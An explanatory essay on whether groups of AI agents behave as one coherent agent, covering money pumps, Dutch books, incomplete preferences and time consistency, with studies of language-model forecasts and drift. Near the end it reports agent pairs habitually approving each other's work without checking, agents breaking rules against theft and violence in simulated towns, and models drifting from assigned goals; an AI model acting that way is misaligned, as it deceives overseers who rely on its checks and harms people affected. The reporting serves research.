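Someone might object that changing a group's speaking order, size or final author creates a different group. If so, a different choice under the new procedure would not show inconsistency, just as the disagreement between the cost agent and the security agent does not make either of them inconsistent.

The objection is strongest when the membership changes. A committee that grows from two members to six has four new members whose preferences count, so groups of different sizes in the naming game did not have to agree with one another. One copy of GPT-4.1 is also not obviously the same agent as three copies in discussion. The objection does not apply to framing, where only the words change and the members and procedure stay the same.

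The objection is too broad when applied to speaking order. Suppose the purchasing agents speak in the order in which they happen to finish their research. If each order made a different agent, the firm would have a new buyer whenever a slow search changed the order, and its records could never contain an inconsistency. By the same reasoning, a person who chose differently before and after lunch would count as two people, each perfectly coherent. A test can find incoherence only if the investigator decides what counts as the agent before seeing the choices.

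One way to decide whether a change produces a new system is to look at how the system runs in ordinary use. Some features, such as the order in which messages arrive, vary without anyone deciding to change them. The system remains the same when they vary, and its choices should not depend on them. If the owner deliberately adds agents or appoints a new coordinator, the investigator can reasonably treat the result as a new system. The distinction will not always be clear, but making it before the test prevents the investigator from excusing every failure afterwards by claiming that the system had changed.

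Accepting the objection would also require the firm to test every speaking order, because if each procedure creates a separate agent, a pass under one order is no evidence about any other. The same problem arises with the couple, who bought like one consistent buyer when Ann received the income and like a different one when Ben did. No single utility function explains everything they bought, whether we call them one household or two.

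Rovane's account of agency suggests a more direct test. If the system chose supplier A when the cost agent spoke first and supplier C when the security agent did, the investigator could show it both decisions and ask it to settle on one. A single agent is committed to resolving this conflict, while two separate agents could continue to disagree. No published study appears to have tried this with AI agents. Speaking order could also affect this second discussion, so the investigator would have to run it in every order and check whether the system settled on the same supplier each time.

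## Can a group be led into a sure loss, and what follows if it cannot?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose the purchasing agents have a contract with A and decide every trade by majority vote. A trader who knows their votes form a cycle offers three switches for a fee of 100 each. The agents dislike paying, but the fee is too small to change any vote.

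| Offer | For | Against | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to C | Speed, security | Cost | 100 |
| Switch from C to B | Cost, speed | Security | 200 |
| Switch from B to A | Cost, security | Speed | 300 |

The firm now has the contract it started with and 300 less. Each agent voted for two of the three switches, yet all three agree that the result is worse than doing nothing. If the trader had offered the switches as a package, all three would have voted against it. The trader couldn't have done this to any one agent alone, because each would have refused one of the switches.

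### What the pump assumes

The pump works because the group votes on each trade alone, does not look ahead and keeps no record of past trades. Suppose instead that the agents know all three offers in advance, and that the trader leaves for good after a refusal. The agents can then reason backwards from the third offer. The group would accept that offer, so accepting the second would mean exchanging C for A. The speed and security agents prefer C to A, so the group would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C, which a majority prefers to A. The group pays one fee and stops trading, with the cost agent worse off and the other two better off.

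Looking ahead doesn't protect the group from a more persistent trader. Say there are three rounds, and in each one the trader offers whichever supplier a majority prefers to the current one, even if the group refused that offer in the previous round. The group will accept in the last round. In any earlier round, accepting means finishing one step further around the cycle than refusing would, and a majority always prefers the next step. In the first round, for example, the choice is between finishing with A after three fees and finishing with B after two, and A beats B. The group therefore accepts all three offers and pays 300, even though it foresees this outcome.

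Keeping a record of the suppliers it has paid to leave protects the group better. If the group refuses to go back to any of them, it stops at B after two fees. The cost and security agents would rather have kept A, but B is the speed agent's favourite, so the members no longer all regret the loss.

### The money pump index

A trader can exploit inconsistent purchases too. When two agents took turns spending from a shared account, each paid 10 for a bundle that would have cost 8 at the prices the other faced. A trader could buy each bundle for 8 and sell it to the account for 10, making a total profit of 4 on the account's spending of 20. The money pump index, which Echenique and two colleagues proposed in 2011, divides the profit by the spending, which gives 0.20 here. The profit is hypothetical, since a real trader would need to know both sets of prices in advance and hold the goods between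 purchases.

Andrews notes that this kind of index is positive exactly when purchases fail GARP, whereas the CCEI can equal 1 even when they fail it. The drawback he mentions is that the index can jump. Suppose the first agent gradually buys more of good 1 and less of good 2. When it reaches equal amounts, 3⅓ of each, its bundle costs 10 at either set of prices. The trader can still make 2 on the other bundle, so the index is 0.10, although the CCEI is already 1. If the agent buys even slightly more of good 1, the purchases satisfy GARP and the index drops from 0.10 to 0.

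### Dutch books

A trader can also exploit stated probabilities. Suppose a chooser puts the chance that supplier B passes its audit at 60 per cent and the chance that it fails at 50 per cent. If the chooser is willing to bet at those probabilities, it will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if B passes and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if B fails. A trader who sells it both bets collects 1.10 and pays out 1, because exactly one bet will win. A set of bets that guarantees the chooser a loss is called a Dutch book.

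Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a chooser's probabilities for a finite list of events allow no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the chooser a loss, exactly when they fit some probability distribution. If the probabilities fit a distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under it, so no combination of the bets can make a profit in every outcome. For the other direction, Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, use a standard result from linear algebra. Either some combination of the bets loses money for the chooser in every outcome, or some distribution gives every bet the chooser accepts an average payoff of at least zero.

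The theorem assumes that the chooser will take either side of a bet at its stated probability and that accepting one bet does not affect its willingness to accept another. Nau and McCardle consider the second assumption reasonable only for small stakes. A cautious firm might accept any one of ten large bets but refuse to take all ten together.

A computer can search for the best Dutch book by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity subject to linear limits. The program first lists every combination of events that could occur. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, the trader's profit in outcome j is

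Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The program chooses the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible, with total stakes of at most 1. Without that limit, the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a model's forecasts of a share price. The model put the chance of a small fall at 0.4000, the chance of a small rise at 0.3833 and the chance of one or the other at 0.8167, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the first two and a third against the combined event gains a third of the difference, about 0.011, whatever the share price does. Moving each forecast by that same amount would make the three coherent, and no smaller limit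 on the changes would be enough.

### Two coherent agents, one account

A group can lose money in a way that a single coherent forecaster cannot. Suppose two agents can each place bets from a shared account. One gives B a 60 per cent chance of passing its audit and a 40 per cent chance of failing. The other reverses these figures. Each agent's probabilities add up to 1, so no trader could make a Dutch book against either alone.

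But a trader can sell the first agent a 1-unit bet on a pass for 0.60 and buy the same bet from the second for 0.40. If B passes, the trader pays 1 to one agent and receives 1 from the other. If B fails, neither bet pays. Either way, the account is 0.20 poorer. (The linear program would report 0.10, because the stakes total 2. That is also how far each agent would have to move for both to say 50 per cent.)

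The agents could protect the account by trading with each other first. A bet at 0.50 looks good to both of them, and they can keep betting until neither wants to buy at a price the other would accept. Nau and McCardle point out that once a market clears in this way, all its members' betting prices must agree. Their beliefs may still differ, because the price an agent will pay depends on how likely it thinks the event is and on how much it would value extra money if the event happened. This protection requires each agent to have its own budget, because a bet between agents that draw on the same account moves no money.

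Another remedy is to quote the average of the agents' probabilities. The average of two coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent, but, as Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes, this can fail for conditional probabilities. Suppose one agent puts the chance of a strike at 80 per cent and the chance of a late delivery, if there is a strike, at 50 per cent. The other's figures are 20 and 90. The chance of a strike and a late delivery together is then 40 per cent for the first agent and 18 for the second. If the group averages each figure separately, it quotes 0.50 for a strike, 0.70 for lateness given a strike, and 0.29 for both. But half of 0.70 is 0.35, and a trader can take the difference:

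| Trader's bet | Strike, late | Strike, on time | No strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a bet on lateness at 0.70, refunded if there is no strike | −0.30 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Buy a bet on "strike and late" at 0.29 | +0.71 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Sell 0.7 of a bet on a strike at 0.50 | −0.35 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Total | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

This resembles the vote on whether to sign with B, in which the majority accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion, and the remedy is similar. If the group averages only the probabilities of a strike and of a strike and lateness together, then calculates the probability of lateness given a strike from those two averages, it quotes 0.58 and the trader gains nothing.

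### Betting against language models

No published study appears to have run a money pump or a Dutch book against a group of language-model agents. The experiments so far test single models.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues made an early attempt in 2025. As Andrews describes it, they asked models to forecast logically related events and measured how much an adversary could improve those forecasts whatever happened. Models that reasoned at length still made substantial errors, and more consistent models were also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues checked selected relationships, such as that between an event and its opposite, whereas the linear program covers everything the laws of probability imply about the events.

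Andrews and Sarkar ran that program on fifteen models in September 2026. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users, and repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date.

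GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the most coherent. The profit a trader could have guaranteed against it averaged 0.2 per cent of the total stake, and was at least 1 per cent in 6 of the 100 cases. Against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, it averaged 20 per cent. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, but the models ranked in a very similar order on both, with a correlation of 0.91.

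Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark that they had just had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes increased the guaranteed profit. The largest increases came from an optimistic note and from one whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Notes like these could raise the profit tenfold. The gut-feeling note was the same for every question, so if it pulled the model's answers towards 70 per cent, it would have done so for both an event and its opposite, even though the two can't both be likely.

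Giving the model useful information did not reliably make it more coherent either. It became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when the prompt told it to count them itself. A relevant news headline also made it less coherent.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 per cent of the time, so averaging the runs removed little of the incoherence. Averaging the answers of a group of copies of one model that all see the same prompt would probably do no better. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared.

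*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar difference between separate and shared conversations. Three models answered 30 sets of questions about future events, which tested whether their probabilities added up to 1, were at least as high for a broader event as for a narrower one, and were the same for two descriptions of one event. In separate conversations, most models allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the sets for most types of question. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Agents that can read one another's forecasts may therefore be harder to exploit than agents that forecast separately, though no one has tested this on a group.

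Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why one model can behave like two agents with a shared account. A model might learn from two authors with different writing styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If it predicts their text as well as possible, it will assign the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first author's style. If the styles identify the author 60 per cent of the time, the model assigns the claim 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other, and a trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 gains 0.20. More data would not close this gap, because the model's predictions are already optimal.

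Dragonevskiy accepts that style in the training text is evidence about who is writing, but argues that the model is still mistaken, because a user's choice of wording is not evidence of whether a claim is true. In his experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers in a single format were nearly coherent, but a trader who compared formats, or compared claims with their negations, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. He also trained models against an automated trader. This greatly reduced the incoherence between claims and their negations, but half the first runs ended with uninformative answers. That trader cannot exploit a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question and to its negation, but such forecasts are useless to anyone else.

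### A committee that can't be pumped

A group that never accepts a sure loss need not have a single utility function. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives the example of a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. If they have a pepperoni pizza, the first member vetoes swapping it for a mushroom one. If they have a mushroom pizza, the second vetoes the reverse trade. No trader can lead this committee in a circle, because it accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off.

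Giving each purchasing agent a veto stops the money pump in the same way. The cost agent blocks the switch from A to C, the security agent blocks C to B, and the speed agent blocks B to A, so the firm keeps whichever supplier it has.

The committee has no utility function because its preferences are incomplete. It is not indifferent between A and C, since it would also refuse C at a discount too small to win over the cost agent.

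A veto also protects the two agents with the shared account. If both must approve every bet, the account buys the bet on a pass only at 0.40 or less and sells it only at 0.60 or more, so a trader can no longer buy low from one agent and sell high to the other. Nau and McCardle allow for separate buying and selling prices, and a weaker form of de Finetti's result still holds, in which the prices are safe if at least one probability distribution fits between them. The account's probability for a pass is then a range from 40 to 60 per cent instead of a single number.

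Wentworth proves that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest committee that represents them may be smaller than the real one. The three purchasing agents agree on no pair of suppliers, so together they have no preferences among A, B and C. Two agents with opposite rankings (A, B, C and C, B, A) would behave the same way, so an outsider who saw only which trades the firm refused could not tell that it had three agents.

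He considers markets a real example. A market is hard to exploit, but whether it accepts a trade depends on how wealth is distributed among its members, so two markets with the same total goods and the same prices can respond differently. Including the distribution of wealth in the description of each option doesn't give the market a complete ranking, because its members will not voluntarily move to a distribution that makes some of them poorer.

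The committee has a weakness that the trader's offers do not reveal. If the firm has no supplier yet, it has none to keep, and the vetoes block every choice. Wentworth, answering a similar question about pizza, says that the committee's preferences do not determine what it does then. Some other feature of the system must determine the choice.

### Would the members sign a contract?

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members want, and that the members can fix this by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

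Their example uses pizza again, but it also works with suppliers. This version has only the cost and security agents, and B+ is supplier B with a year of free support. Both agents prefer B+ to B, but the cost agent ranks C below both and the security agent ranks C above both. Suppose the firm expects to make 30 decisions. In 10 it will have B and can switch to C, and in the other 20 it will have C and can switch to B+. With vetoes, the cost agent blocks the first kind of switch and the security agent blocks the second.

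Now suppose the cost agent gives up its veto completely, and a coin toss decides whether the security agent may use its own. The table shows the average number of decisions that end with each supplier.

| Rule | B | C | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents keep their vetoes | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Contract | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The firm ends up with C as often as before, but every B has become a B+, so both agents expect to gain. The coin matters because the second kind of decision is twice as common as the first. If the security agent gave up its veto every time, the firm would have C only 10 times instead of 20, and the security agent might refuse to sign.

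Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have reason to keep making such contracts until no gains of this kind remain, and that the group then acts as if it maximised one utility function. If they are right, incomplete preferences are unstable in any group whose members can make binding agreements.

They list several weak points. The members must agree on how often each kind of offer will come up, because an agent that expected mostly the first kind would want a different coin. The members must also be shortsighted when they vote on trades but farsighted when they sign the contract, which makes most sense if a designer writes the contract for them. Bargaining over who gives up what can also break down. The cost agent might hold out for a better coin, and if neither agent knows how much the other minds giving something up, they may fail to reach a deal that would have suited both.

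Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the conclusion more directly. He describes a rule for choosing between plans instead of single trades. The chooser may take any plan still open to it that it finds acceptable, unless that plan is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that a chooser following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

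Suppose the firm has B and knows that it could switch to C and then to B+. If each agent can veto each switch, the cost agent blocks the first one. If the committee votes on whole plans instead, both agents approve the two switches together, because they lead from B to B+. The committee can approve this plan without forming a preference between B and C, so it may still choose either when those are the only options.

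The rule never fully completes the preferences, even though past choices rule out more and more future ones. Petersen compares the chooser to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as acceptably have gone the other way. When the chooser meets options it had not foreseen, its earlier choices can close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves a limit on how many, and some always remain.

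Petersen's result depends on what the group can foresee. A committee that does not know about the offer of B+ will miss it, but it also has no reason to sign a contract, because it doesn't know it is missing anything.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent either maximises expected utility or can be led to choose something worse by its own standards. The appeal matters because it suggests that competition and training will push capable AI systems, including groups, towards a single utility function. Critics reply that no such theorem exists, and they go through the usual candidates:

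- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers choosers that meet its four axioms, one of which is completeness. It does not mention losses.
- De Finetti's theorem does concern losses, but it restricts only probabilities. A chooser with perfectly coherent probabilities can have any preferences at all.
- The complete class theorem, from statistics, shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities unless another policy is better. But it assumes that the chooser can already rank all the outcomes.

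The critics are right about what these theorems prove. Money pump arguments are separate from the theorems and depend on assumptions about how the chooser trades, as the purchasing agents' record of past suppliers shows. The argument against cyclic preferences is the most convincing. The argument against incomplete preferences works only if the chooser ignores options it has already turned down.

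Defenders can make a weaker claim that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, a designer could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, and that it might well be simpler. That could be true, but it is a prediction about what people will build and what training will favour. It would not show that an existing group that resists exploitation has one utility function.

Petersen wrote his proofs in support of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to shut down. If every capable system had to close those gaps, the proposal would fail.

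### Joint freedom from arbitrage

A group with conflicting goals can also avoid a sure loss without vetoes. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) extends de Finetti's test to players in a game, each with its own known utility function. An outside observer offers them bets on how they will play. If a player chooses one action over another, the observer infers that the player would accept a bet paying the difference between the two actions' payoffs. The observer may combine bets with different players and does not care which of them loses. An outcome is jointly coherent if the observer cannot profit from it without risking a loss in some other outcome.

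They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player can expect to gain by deviating if the others follow their instructions. Suppose the cost agent and the security agent each name a supplier, and the firm signs only if the names match. The cost agent prefers that both name A, the security agent prefers that both name C, and both prefer either match to a mismatch. If a coordinator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell both agents to name A or both to name C, following its instructions is a correlated equilibrium. Each agent complies because it prefers a match, without adopting the other's goal.

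If the observer cannot make a sure profit from the players, their play fits a single probability distribution over the outcomes of the game, as though they had all started from the same beliefs. They can still have completely different utility functions.

Joint coherence can even lead a group away from what a single agent would do. Suppose two research agents each decide whether to share their findings. The payoffs, in each agent's own utility, are as follows:

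| | Second shares | Second withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First withholds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets 1 more by withholding than by sharing, whatever the other does. The observer therefore treats an agent that shares as having accepted a bet that is certain to lose 1. If both share, the observer collects 2. If both withhold, the bets do not apply and the observer collects nothing. Mutual withholding is the only jointly coherent outcome, although both agents would be better off if both shared. A single agent that controlled both decisions and cared equally about the two payoffs would share in both, for a total of 6 instead of 2.

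## Do a group's preferences stay consistent over time?

Suppose a multi-agent purchasing system decides on Monday to sign with supplier B if B passes its audit. B passes, but on Friday the system signs with supplier C. Whether this is evidence against the system being a single rational agent depends on why it changed its choice.

The agents may have switched because they learned something. If C cut its price on Wednesday, a single rational buyer might have done the same. To check, the investigator can give the news to a copy of the system as it was on Monday. If the copy also picks C, the switch came from the new information rather than a change in preferences.

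The choice may also vary at random. A system that picks B in 60 per cent of runs on both days will give different answers on Monday and Friday 48 per cent of the time. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeated some of its questions to eight models after three or four weeks and counted how often each model made the same choice. But a single repeat cannot distinguish random variation from a lasting change, so the investigator needs many runs on each date. Random variation is only weak evidence that the system is not a single agent, because a rational buyer may toss a coin between two suppliers it considers equally good, although it would then keep to the result.

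Drift occurs when a group's preferences shift gradually during an interaction and no new fact explains the shift. It counts more heavily against unity because Pettit requires a group to remember its earlier decisions.

Finally, the members or their influence may have changed. If the owner replaced the security agent on Wednesday, Friday's choice may belong to a new system. If the same three agents remain but the cost agent has more say than before, the reversal does count against the group being a single agent, because nothing the group believes or wants explains it.

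A group can also abandon a plan when none of these things has happened.

### Patient and impatient members

Suppose two agents share a budget and differ only in patience. Each multiplies a benefit by a discount factor for every year it has to wait. The first agent's factor is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5. The group gives them equal weight and averages their valuations:

| Benefit | First agent | Second agent | Group |
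|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 in one year | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 in one year | 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 14 in two years | 11.34 | 3.5 | 7.42 |

The first agent always prefers to wait a year for 14 rather than take 10, and the second never does, so both are consistent over time. The group, which averages their valuations, takes 10 now over 14 in a year, but it plans to wait when the same choice is a year away. If it averages the valuations again after that year, it will drop the plan and take the 10.

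Economists call this pattern present bias. It arises because the impatient agent cares so little about distant years that it barely affects how the group values them. The group's discount factor is 0.70 between this year and next, 0.76 between next year and the one after, and rises towards 0.9 in later years. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the factor is above 10/14, or about 0.71.

The group would be consistent if it instead used a factor of 0.7 every year. But suppose someone offers it 47 more now, 140 less next year and 100 more the year after. The first agent values this at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 and the second at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, so both want it. With a factor of 0.7, the group values it at 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 and refuses.

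Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if the members' discount factors differ, any group utility function that respects their unanimous preferences is either time-inconsistent or follows a single member's preferences. Their proof, which assumes smooth utility functions, constructs an offer like the one above for any discount factor that no member has. The result holds for every group with unequal discount factors, whereas Arrow's theorem shows only that aggregation fails for some combinations of rankings.

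The theorem applies only to choices that include streams of benefits lasting several years. If the group only ever chose between single payments, a constant factor of 0.7 would be both consistent and acceptable to everyone. The reversal over 10 and 14 therefore comes from averaging the valuations. The full conflict between consistency and acceptability to everyone arises with a multi-year contract.

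Majority voting avoids present bias in choices like 10 against 14, because no individual voter reverses. But with longer streams it can produce cycles. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. Here are their valuations of three possible changes to a plan:

| Change (now, next year, year after) | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
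| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

The second row beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

### Preferences that depend on the date

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time-consistent after all. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: the group carries out its earlier plan when the date arrives.
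- Stationarity: at any one date, the group's ranking of two options stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
- Time invariance: the group evaluates the future in the same way whatever the date.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that takes its members' unequal discount factors into account cannot be stationary, so it cannot be both time invariant and time consistent. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so the group in their analysis is time inconsistent. Without that assumption, the group can stick to its plans.

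To do so, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. After one year, the equal weights in the example are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or 64 per cent for the patient agent and 36 per cent for the impatient one. The group now values 14 in a year at 10.6, which is more than the 10 it could take at once, so it waits as planned. After five years the patient agent has 95 per cent of the weight. The group would make the same choices if the weights never changed and both agents always judged the plan from its starting date.

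Millner and Heal argue that resetting the weights can be less fair than allowing that shift in power. They imagine twins who inherit equal shares. Ten years later, one has spent most of hers and the other has saved. A planner who applied equal weights again would take some of the saver's money and give it to the spender, which most people would find unjust. Time invariance seems more realistic to them when each generation decides for itself, because earlier generations no longer have a say. A multi-agent system that starts every run with fresh copies is more like a series of generations than like the twins, unless each copy receives the plan's start time and original weights.

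### Experiments with people

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked 60 people to act as social planners, each choosing payments for a group of three others. The researchers simulated impatience by paying members less for tokens that stood for later periods, at a different rate for each member, so nobody had to wait for money. Three-quarters of the planners were present-biased, and one was time-consistent.

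In one pair of questions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the planner chose. Giving the first two 105 tokens each immediately had a combined value of 210, compared with 176 for giving them 160 each one period later. When both options were delayed by another period, the totals were 116 and 136. A planner who chose the option with the higher total would therefore switch from the earlier payment to the later one, and more than a third of the planners made this switch.

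Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once and never returned to a plan after its first part had taken effect. The experiment therefore showed that the planners' preferences were not stationary, but it did not show that they would have broken a plan. Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study of household spending that rejected a model with constant weights and found considerable support for one in which the weights shift as they describe.

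In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013) recruited 60 people in Rennes, put them in groups of five, and had them attend three sessions over eight weeks. Participants stated the smallest early payment they would accept instead of €100 four or eight weeks later. For groups, the later payment was €500. Group members saw one another's figures in four straw polls before a final vote, and the median vote became the group's answer.

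The groups showed no reliable inconsistency, while individuals did on one of the two tests. But the individuals' average deviation was only about 3 per cent, and it was the opposite of present bias, since they were slightly more patient when the date arrived than they had planned to be. The groups' consistency can be explained by their patience. Ten of the 12 usually refused to accept less than the full €500 for early payment, and a group that never discounts the future cannot show present bias. The polls seem to have produced this patience by moving members towards the full amount. Combining the members' private answers does not explain it, because a simulated planner that did so was inconsistent on one of the two tests.

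In Pakistan, by contrast, groups were less consistent than individuals. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, had 425 female community health workers divide household visits between two days a week apart, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. The workers chose a week before the first day and again on that day. When choosing on the day, individuals gave it about 9 per cent fewer visits than they had planned, and pairs 13 per cent fewer. The pair's present bias came mostly from its more present-biased member. A bigger difference between the members' discount factors also contributed, as the theorem would suggest.

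Chaudhry and Hussain think that work is a better measure of time preference than money, because people can borrow or save money outside an experiment and may doubt that a later payment will arrive. That may explain part of the disagreement with the French study, but the French groups also followed a different procedure, with four rounds of polling, a median rule and an obvious figure to settle on. A designer who wants a group of agents to keep its plans might therefore learn more from how the French groups decided than from the fact that they were groups.

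### Do AI agents keep their goals and roles?

No published study appears to have tested whether a group of language-model agents carries out its own plan when nothing has changed since the plan was made. Single models have been tested on how they value the future. *Utility Engineering* tested GPT-4o with choices between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months. As the delay grew, the value the model placed on later money fell steeply at first and then more slowly, along a hyperbolic curve. Jackson and Yariv show that averaging over a group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 also produces a hyperbolic curve, so a single model can discount the future in the same way as a group whose members discount it at different rates.

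Other models choose less consistently. Tak and colleagues found that most models' choices between earlier and later payments did not fit any normal pattern of discounting, even when several of the models reasoned first. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the implied discount rates varied widely from one trial to the next. Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes that the group's members are themselves consistent, which may not be true of many language models.

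Goals are more stable, at least in single agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while using messages and news to push them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the seven newer models barely drifted.

The newer models did worse when they replaced GPT-4o-mini partway through and inherited the record of its drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it started afresh. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its original goal throughout the experiments. In a related test, the instructions changed after 15 steps to make cutting emissions the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasoned first usually switched. An agent's past behaviour can therefore influence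 it more than its current instructions do.

Evidence on whether models keep the same persona throughout a conversation is mixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models and found that they drifted from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but mostly not in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked 23 models questions about their identity during a long coding session and found drift across providers, often early on. A single reminder restored the persona, though results from control messages suggested that almost any interruption might have helped. The two studies measured different things, and neither measured preferences. Persona drift need not change preferences, since an agent could describe itself differently and still choose the same supplier.

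Drift does not necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from a user's instructions levelled off during a conversation, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which they settled.

### Stable members in a changing group

In groups, an agent can drift by putting its own role ahead of the shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checking agent that rejects work that is already good enough. In the purchasing system, a security agent would drift in the same way if it found fault with every supplier, even though its instructions had not changed. Discussion may also make roles less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that instructions to debate made agents in groups less likely to keep their personas.

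The largest measurement of values in a population of agents found little drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the values of real survey respondents and had pairs of them discuss topics such as the retirement age. The agents had about six conversations each on average, and kept summaries of their earlier ones. Between 2 and 6 per cent of agents drifted by the stricter measure, depending on the model.

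The population still ended up far from its assigned values. The share of agents that combined traditional values with a strong concern for security was supposed to be 10 per cent, but finished at 18 to 39 per cent. Atif and colleagues describe this as a distortion that repeated interaction can cause. Most of it was probably there from the start, though, because more than half the agents failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. An investigator who compared a group's final choices with its written instructions, rather than with its own first choices, could mistake this early failure for a change over time.

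In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. In a town where all ten agents ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.6 per cent of actions broke rules against theft, violence or arson. In a town with a mix of models, the rate for the Grok 4.1 Fast agents was 0.4 per cent. This suggests that an agent's conduct depends partly on its companions, but the figures come from one run of each town. Only three agents in the mixed town survived to the end, so any change in the town's behaviour over time could be partly due to the loss of members.

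### When the stability is in the document

Shared memory or a written plan could help keep a group's preferences consistent. The agents would not have to decide the same question again days later, so random variation would matter less. New members could read what the group had decided and why. The record could also include the starting date and weights that Millner and Heal's rule requires.

*Relic* (2026) describes a system in which replacing a member wipes its private memory, but the shared work can survive, and a new group can receive a package of protocols and responsibilities. Without such a record, a joint habit can disappear when one member leaves. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents had developed a habit of approving each other's work without checking it. After a newcomer with no memory replaced one agent in a pair, the remaining agent kept the habit, but the newcomer did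 not adopt it.

An agent's written persona can stay the same while the agent stops acting as that persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated an agent called Paul, run on Claude Opus 4.5, that one day began to treat Paul as someone else. The software had supplied Paul's written persona when the session started but not when it resumed. When experiments repeated this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong after automated check-ins. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the software supplied the persona at every turn.

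The conversation history was intact in all these sessions, and it could sometimes keep the agent acting as Paul. In 20 sessions, the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a rich conversation with a person rather than an automated check-in, and none of these agents stopped acting as Paul immediately. Agents could also behave normally without having recovered. Of 18 that seemed to have recovered after a user corrected them, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who it was.

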